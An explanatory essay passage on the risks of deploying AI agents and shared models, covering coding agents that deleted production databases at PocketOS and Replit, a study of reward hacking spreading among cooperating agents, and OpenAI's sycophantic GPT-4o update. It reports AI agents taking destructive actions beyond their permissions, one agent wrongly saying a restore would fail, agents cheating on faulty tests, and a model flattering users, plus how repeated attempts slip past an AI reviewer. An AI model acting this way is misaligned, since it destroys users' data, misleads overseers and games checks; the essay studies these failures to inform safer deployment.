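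Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The reply does quote one of the rules meant to prevent such accidents, which prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent deleted the volume with a request to Railway, not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. Crane concluded that written instructions can't be the only safeguard and that the systems carrying out a command must enforce the limits. That conclusion would hold even with better instructions, because a model may not follow them.

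PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane complained that every Railway token has full powers. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. The limits he lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains could therefore probably still have deleted the live database, while one limited to staging could not.

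Railway's website kept a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the customer had made a mistake. Its application programming interface (API), which other programs use to send commands, deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent could easily supply the name, so only the text message would work, but waiting for a reply would delay every script that deletes temporary storage. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the API, which doesn't slow scripts but requires Railway to store deleted data for two more days. The delay helps only customers who notice a deletion within 48 hours, but it would have been long enough for Crane, who alerted Railway within ten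 minutes.

The backups caused the most confusion. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. But Railway kept "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab said the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

After the deletion, rental firms had customers at the counter on Saturday morning and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake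 Cooper, connecting with Crane. Most of the delay therefore came before the technical work began.

Cursor had made no public statement about its part in the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In February, Cursor engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland warned in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that a mistaken agent can delete databases. They described a sandbox, a controlled environment that restricts which files and internet sites a command can reach. A third of requests on supported platforms were using it. Under the default settings now listed in Cursor's *Run Modes*, a sandboxed command could not reach Railway because it is not among the permitted sites. Crane does not mention whether PocketOS used the sandbox or whether anyone approved the command, so it is unclear which of Cursor's safeguards failed.

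Railway's 48-hour delay was probably the most valuable change, because it works no matter what the model does or which token it finds. A recent backup with another company would have protected PocketOS without relying on Railway.

### Replit and later deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live production database. The agent then told him that restoring the data would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

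Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development and production databases automatically, improving the restore function and building a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

Separating development and production databases addresses the main fault at Replit, where an agent doing development work could reach live data. It would not have been enough at PocketOS, which already had a separate staging environment, because a stored token gave the agent access to production. Test and production environments therefore need separate credentials as well as separate data.

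In both cases, the first reports overstated the damage, but later accidents ended worse. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Another agent, with access to a production server, reportedly erased a finished season of a television show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

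### How errors build up over many steps

An agent usually takes many steps to finish a task, and any of them can go wrong. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, failures are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability that every step succeeds is *pⁿ*. For 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Success rate of each step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
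|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |

This calculation is too pessimistic for a system that checks its work. Suppose software detects 90% of failed steps and retries each one once, with the same 99% chance of success. A step then succeeds with probability 0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99), or about 99.9%, and all 20 steps succeed about 98% of the time. The check missed nearly all the remaining failures, so improving it would help more than adding retries. Coding agents benefit from this kind of checking because they can run a program's tests, read the error message and correct the code.

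The result also changes if failures are not independent. If all the failures occur in the same 1% of tasks, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, 99% of tasks succeed from start to finish. Retries help much less with those failures, because the instructions are still ambiguous. An error can also make later steps more likely to fail, which makes the simple calculation too optimistic. For example, an agent that has opened the wrong customer's file may carry out the next ten steps correctly but on the wrong account.

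At PocketOS, the agent detected a login error in staging and destroyed the database while trying to fix it. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, where a person might stop and ask for help. Deployers therefore need to limit what an agent may do when a step fails, and telling it to keep trying until the task works can be dangerous.

Even an ordinary retry can do harm if the action has effects outside the system. Suppose an agent sends a payment and receives no reply. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost, in which case a retry pays twice. Payment systems commonly guard against this by letting the sender attach a unique number to each request, so the receiver can recognise and ignore a repeat.

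### Silent faults in the data

Some faults are harder to notice than a deleted database because the system keeps running and its answers remain plausible. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out that the model's own code is only a small part of a working machine-learning system. Most of the code collects and checks data, converts it into the model's inputs, delivers the results and monitors the system. The team running the model often doesn't control all of this code, and a change anywhere in it can alter the output.

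Conventional software often stops when an input is missing or has the wrong form, but a model will usually accept any input of the right type. Suppose a hospital's records system starts sending patients' weights in pounds, but a model that recommends doses still reads them as kilograms. A patient who weighs 70 kg now appears to weigh 154 kg. At 10 mg per kilogram, the recommended dose rises from 700 mg to 1,540 mg, and no part of the software reports an error.

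Language models can also produce a fluent answer from very little information. A customer service chatbot may look up the company's refund policy before it replies. If the search finds last year's policy, the answer will be out of date, though still clear and well written. If the search returns nothing, the model may answer from what it learned in training, and the customer can't tell the difference. A test that always supplies the correct document won't reveal either fault.

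Sculley and colleagues also described how correcting a model's input data can make its predictions worse. If a sensor has always read too high, a model trained on its readings has adjusted to that. When an engineer fixes the sensor without telling anyone, the model's predictions become less accurate.

Unity Software, which makes tools for video games and places advertisements in them, had an expensive fault of this kind. Its Audience Pinpointer model helps advertisers find the players most likely to be valuable to them. In May 2022, Unity told investors that bad data from a large customer had ruined part of the model's training data, and that a separate fault in its platform had also made the model less accurate. Unity expected the problems to cost it about $110 million that year, including lost revenue and the work of rebuilding and retraining its models. It gave a single figure for both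 faults, so the share due to the bad data is unknown.

Google found a less costly fault in its app store's model by comparing the data the model received in use with its training data. Denis Baylor and colleagues reported in 2017 that a few inputs that were always present in training were always missing from the records of live use. Fixing this raised the rate of app installs from the store's main page by 2%. The store would not have seemed broken before the fix, and an accuracy test on the training data would not have exposed the fault.

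Simple checks catch many such problems. Software can reject an adult weight above 300 kg, refuse a document past its expiry date or stop the chatbot from answering when a search returns nothing. But a range check would accept the 154 kg patient. A check on the average weight of all the hospital's patients would do better, because that average doesn't double overnight.

### What protection costs

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. For PocketOS, this would have meant a token that could only manage domains, or at least one that did not work everywhere. With least privilege, somebody has to create and renew more tokens, and an agent with too little access stops halfway through a task. People under deadline pressure are tempted to grant wide access once to avoid these interruptions.

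Asking a person to approve every action is slow and leads to alert fatigue. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that some of Cursor's business customers had roughly 40% of agent actions blocked. Since May 2026, Cursor has recommended a mode that runs known safe commands immediately, runs others in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a small AI model for review. That model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show exactly how much time users save.

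Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewing model on 6,122 labelled actions from ordinary work and on invented dangerous ones, but they don't publish how often it let a dangerous action through, so their results don't show how safe the mode is. A check that gives different answers on different attempts is particularly weak against an agent that keeps trying. If it blocks a dangerous command 90% of the time, and the attempts are independent, there is a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one of three attempts will get through. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases where the model's answers varied and adjusted its instructions to make them more consistent. Cursor describes these modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

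A sandbox can set a firmer limit and sometimes saves time, because nobody needs to approve actions that can't do much harm. Betts and colleagues found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than others. But the protection must cover every route to the same result. According to a reply in the *Critical incident* thread on Cursor's user forum, one protection for files outside the project applied to the agent's editing tools but not to deletion commands typed in a terminal. Railway had the same gap between its website and its API.

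An agent's access to files also matters, because they may contain tokens it can use. In October 2026, Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project. By default, the agent can still read them without approval. The setting would have helped PocketOS only if the token was in a file outside the project, which is unclear from Crane's account.

A separate test environment costs money to run and takes time to keep similar to the real one. It also delays every change, and teams in a hurry may skip it, as may have happened with the bank patches of November 2026. Making actions reversible often takes less money and time. Railway lets users collect proposed changes and review them before any takes effect, and its 48-hour delay on deletions adds no work when the deletion was intended. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.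 For these, the deployer can only limit who or what may take them, or delay them.

Backups protect against more kinds of failure if they are stored where the agent's credentials don't work. How often to make them depends on the value of recent data. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random moment leaves half a day's records unrecoverable on average, and nearly a full day's at worst. The organisation also needs to practise restoring backups, to check that they are complete and to learn how long restoring them takes.

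The deployer has to decide in advance what happens when the model is unavailable or too slow to be useful. AI Consult, for example, was at first too slow under load. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. An agent that needs five such services at once can't work for about 44 hours a year if their failures don't overlap.

The right fallback depends on the task. A shop can let refunds wait until the next day, but a hospital can't leave urgent cases in a queue. Staff can take over if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work. Switching to another model is faster, but instructions and thresholds that suit one model may not suit another, so the deployer needs to test both. The deployer should also tell users about the switch, or they will trust the replacement as much as the original. Cursor has a backup for its reviewing model. If a company's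 settings make automatic review unavailable, users go back to a fixed list of permitted actions. This interrupts them more often, but it prevents commands from running unreviewed because the reviewer is missing.

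## What changes when one model serves very many people

PocketOS lost its data because one agent had too much access. A model with very little access can also do a lot of harm if enough people use it.

### Errors too rare to find in a test

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. An error that affects one user in a million each week would affect 1,200 people a week, or about 62,000 a year. Each person's risk is as low as in a small service, but the operator needs staff and a procedure to handle a steady flow of cases. A hospital group that uses the same model for 10,000 patients a week would see such an error about once in two years and would probably attribute it to bad luck.

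Tests can rarely rule out errors like this. If trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an error, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without an error, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

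| Trials without an error | Highest rate still possible | Errors a week at that rate, if 1.2 billion people each use the model once |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 |

Ruling out an error that occurs once in a million conversations takes about three million test conversations without the error. If each user has 20 conversations a week and the operator wants to keep the weekly risk per user below one in a million, it takes about 60 million.

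A company can generate three million conversations automatically, but it also has to grade them. Grading software that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three million rewordings of 3,000 questions are worth much less than three million separate questions. In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated patients predicted poorly how real users would do.

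Trials with real users avoid that last problem, but they are usually too small to catch rare errors. A one-week trial with 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including even one case of a one-in-a-million error. The first cases will nearly always appear after release, and the operator will have to recognise them among users' other reports.

### The same average with a different worst month

If 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious model failure in any month, they will have one failure a month between them on average. The average is the same whether they use 100 different models that fail independently or one model with a fault that affects them all.

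| | 100 models, independent failures | One model, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a month without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same month | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

An organisation can't tell from its own record alone whether its failures happen at the same time as those of others using the same model. This matters to anyone who relies on the others as a fallback, such as a hospital that plans to send patients to its neighbours when its own system fails. It also matters to an insurer, which might have to pay 100 claims at once. Waymo's human agents had this kind of problem in the San Francisco blackout, when the cars all sent requests for help at the same time.

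Most real cases lie between the two columns. For two models that answer yes-or-no questions, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both wrongly accept a false claim:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the error rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both models are wrong 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model is wrong whenever the better one is, both are wrong 5% of the time, ten times as often.

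Suppose a company uses the better model to check the other's answers and investigates every disagreement. If the two models' errors are independent, the check exposes 95% of the other model's mistakes. It exposes 78% if the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 50% if they overlap as much as possible. A human reviewer who struggles with the same cases as the AI has the same weakness.

### Two firms that share a ranking

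Sharing a model can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same list.

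An invented example with three candidates, only one of them any good, shows how this works.

| Where the good candidate is ranked | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a firm's own staff | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| By the algorithm | 55% | 26% | 19% |

If both firms buy the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list, so one of them gets the good candidate 81% of the time. If both rely on their own staff, the firm that chooses first gets the good candidate 50% of the time. If it hires someone else, the second firm chooses between the good candidate and one other, and its separate ranking puts the good candidate higher 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%). Together they succeed 82.5% of the time, because a good candidate whom the first firm underrates has another chance with the second.

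Neither firm has a reason to keep its own ranking, however. The next table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40.5% | 44.5% |
| Firm uses its own staff | 39.6% | 41.3% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both buy it and end up at 40.5%. If neither had bought it, both would have had 41.3%.

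The loss in this example is small. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the loss in a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice. If every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, firms acting in their own interest still obtain at least half the best achievable total value. Losing half would be serious, but it is the worst case rather than an estimate. Without the condition on the sources, the loss has no limit.

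### How often different models make the same mistake

The theory compares a shared source of advice with independent ones, but organisations that buy different language models may get less independence than they expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

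Later studies found similar overlap in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but majority voting could not identify which one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

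Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that a panel of nine models from seven model families was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The formula divides the number of models by 1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation. The correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ 4.13. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the result above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, who were themselves divided on some items. For models that interpret images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) puts the value of 17 models at fewer than three independent votes.

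Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times, though it rests on only 17 problems. An insurer that covers users of many different models would underestimate losses in its worst month if it relied only on pairwise correlations.

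Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one reading method. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share also depends on each model's own error rate, so a second model's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

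Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used answers to unrelated questions to measure how differently 38 models construct their text. Groups of five chosen for this kind of difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, but most of the errors remained.

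Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such figures show that models are too alike. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail together on them even if they have nothing else in common. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. For example, OpenAI's models seemed unrelated to one another when the analysis included no other company's models. Jo and colleagues conclude that their data can't settle which explanation is right. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voters.

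A deployer faces the same rate of joint failure under either explanation, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. A different model may avoid a shared habit but will probably not answer a question that is hard for all models. These studies measure only wrong answers, not outages or bad updates. Those often affect one provider at a time, so organisations with different providers still have some protection against them.

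### The case for sharing a model

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the difference may not all be unfair.

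In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that interviews matter mainly when they lead to jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however many algorithms the firms use. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the two firms.) In Kim and colleagues' own job-market simulation, applicants who found work got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan accept, however, that a variety of algorithms can draw on more information than a single one of equal quality.

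The argument about exclusion depends on a fixed number of places, so it doesn't apply to a medical alarm. If 100 hospitals share an alarm that misses a certain kind of patient, no other patient benefits.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. The same is true of other faults. Suppose 100 organisations each handle 10,000 cases a week, and a fault affects one case in a million. An organisation with its own model would wait about two years, on average, for the first case. If all 100 share a model and report problems to the same place, a case turns up about once a week, and one repair can reach all of them.

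A repair to a shared model helps only the users who adopt it, and many organisations kept the first Epic sepsis model for years after the second came out. When the provider can update the model for everyone at once, repairs spread faster, but so do any new faults.

### How cheating spreads among agents

A shared model can spread a fault among users who have no contact with one another. Agents that work together can also spread bad behaviour, because they read one another's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

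Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer.

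When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which software had marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These figures came from live teams, so the difference may partly reflect some problems being easier to cheat on than others. A later experiment avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained.

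| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

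The high starting rate for GPT-5.6 Luna was probably caused by a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. A deployer might easily add a sentence like that to explain how a system works, without expecting it to weaken a rule.

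Cheating can spread between AI agents even when a reviewer catches it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They could still see code in the record that passed the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study larger groups. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds.

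Copying explains only part of this cheating. In the first of those rounds, only the planted agent's six neighbours could have seen its cheat, and they made up about 3% of the agents studied, so most of the 11% must have cheated for another reason. They may have seen honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record. The problem also mattered. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although each network again contained a planted cheater. If the 2% includes those agents, the gap between 44% and 2% partly reflects the difference between the problems.

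Warnings helped most when they came early. When honest agents in the networks warned that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed both the visible and hidden tests.

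All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates don't apply directly to deployed agents. Cheating seems to spread among agents in other settings too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes maths agents that picked up fraudulent proofs from a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strong the effect is in real incidents, because agents that found a message board about cheating were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

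A company that tested each agent alone would have measured an error rate of 7% here, but the rate in use could have been above 90%. The formula for expected harm counts an uncaught error as one loss, but if other agents learn from accepted work, that error can also raise the error rate in all later work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People's reactions can also feed back into a model, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a short explanation within days and a longer one on 2 May 2025.

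According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably pushed the model further towards agreeing.

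The update went through several kinds of checks before launch.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of ChatGPT users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" |

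OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but the testers did not name it explicitly, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Their impressions conflicted with the favourable figures, and the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

A larger user trial would probably not have changed that decision. The rule of three applies to errors too rare to appear in a small sample, but this fault affected the model's general manner, so the users in the trial had very likely met it. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. Flattery raises all of these measures, and the ratings were the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem in training, so the trial had the same blind spot as the training. Ten times as many users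 would have given OpenAI a more precise measurement of how much people liked the new version.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. In wide use, the model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Some people had already reported that ChatGPT was reinforcing their delusions, and the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that the update made an existing problem much worse. Nobody has published a count of the people harmed. If the update had harmed one user in 100,000, a rate invented here for illustration, it would have harmed 5,000 people in a week.

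By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could repair the fault for 500 million people in about a day because they all used a model it controlled and it still had the earlier version, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

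OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test updates before launch and offer a choice of personalities. Only the second account mentioned the expert testers' doubts.

In that second account, OpenAI announced broader changes to its release process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user figures looked good. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early and give it direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had expected this update to be minor and had not announced it in advance.

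Letting testers block a launch addresses the decision that went wrong, but its effect is hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If this happens often, the rule will delay many good updates, and managers may learn to dismiss the testers' warnings, as clinicians dismiss alarms that are usually false.

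## How a whole deployment can be tested, limited and regulated

OpenAI launched its April 2025 update because the checks it relied on did not measure sycophancy. Every way of testing a deployment misses something, so a deployer needs several tests with different gaps. It also needs to limit how the system is used, because the tests will not catch every failure in time.

### Local data and shadow mode

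The cheapest test is to run the model on the deployer's own past cases, whose outcomes are already known. A hospital can compare a sepsis model's scores with what happened to its patients and then choose a threshold. This reveals distribution shift. For example, it would show that Emory's threshold of 37 was too high for Michigan's patients.

How precisely such a test measures a model's sensitivity depends on the number of true cases, which may be small even in a large set of records. If 2% of patients have the condition, 5,000 records contain about 100 true cases. If the model flags 60 of them, its sensitivity is between 50% and 69%, with 95% confidence.

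Past records can also make a model look better than it will be in use. A nurse may notice a symptom at 2 p.m. and enter it at 6 p.m. with the earlier time, so a test that relies on the recorded time gives the model the symptom four hours before the live system would have had it. The test must give the model only what the live system would have held at each moment. Even then, a test on past records can't show whether anyone would read the alerts, because it involves no users.

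Shadow mode tests the live connection while hiding the model's output from staff. The deployer can count the alerts staff would receive in a day, as Penda did for its comparison group. The deployer can also find inputs that arrive late or not at all, and measure how long the model takes to respond.

This method doesn't show what people would do with the output. It also works poorly for an agent that takes several steps. Suppose the agent would have offered a customer a refund, but the clerk handling the case asked for a receipt. The customer's next message answers the clerk, so the deployer can't use it to test what the agent would have done next.

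### Trials with real users

A trial gives the model to the people who would use it and compares their results with those under current practice, ideally by assigning users at random. It reveals failures in how people and the model interact, such as when participants in Bean and colleagues' study left information out of their messages. Comparing the results with current practice is as important as testing with real users, and the Swedish screening trial is a good example of how to do it.

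The result applies to the deployment as the researchers ran it, including the training and support they gave. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors after coaching began, so a clinic that installs the same software without coaching shouldn't expect the same benefit. A trial of a few months can also miss a slow loss of skill among reviewers. If a trial measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's user trial did, adding participants won't help.

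### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

In ordinary work, a deployer sees the errors its reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, so it can't calculate the catch rate. It can estimate the rate by mixing deliberately wrong outputs into the reviewers' normal cases and counting how many they find. Airport security services have long tested staff this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

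Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If the model makes 1,000 errors a month, reviewers may miss between 280 and 540 of them. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way takes roughly 370 planted errors. A team of ten who each check 100 cases a day, with one planted error in every 50 cases, would need about 19 working days to see that many.

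The interval assumes that the planted errors are typical of the real ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the deployer plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see three times as many errors as they otherwise would.

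Deployers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so the method doesn't test whether reviewers catch unexpected kinds. It also needs software that removes every planted error before anyone acts on it, even if a reviewer has approved it. The same test should include cases where the model's output is known to be correct, because they show how often reviewers wrongly overrule the model.

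### Load tests of the reviewers

A load test sends reviewers more cases than usual and measures how long the cases wait and how many errors the reviewers catch. It reveals a shortage of oversight capacity before a busy day comes. The extra cases should include planted errors, because waiting times alone would not show whether reviewers are keeping up by hurrying.

The test should also include a sudden burst of similar requests, because a single event such as San Francisco's blackout produces many at once. Software engineers can simulate the cars or customers sending the requests, but real people have to answer them. A drill of an hour or two won't show how tired those people would be after a week of this work. They may also work harder than usual if they know they are in a drill.

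### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, the deployer gives the system to perhaps 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, expanding further only if the results meet conditions it wrote down beforehand. This reveals failures that appear only with real users and work, while few people are exposed to them. It is much less likely to reveal rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a release of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

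| Sessions in the release | Chance of at least one case of the harm |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The third row uses the rule of three again. The table assumes that the company hears about every case. If users report only one case in ten, the company needs ten times as many sessions to have the same chance of learning about the harm.

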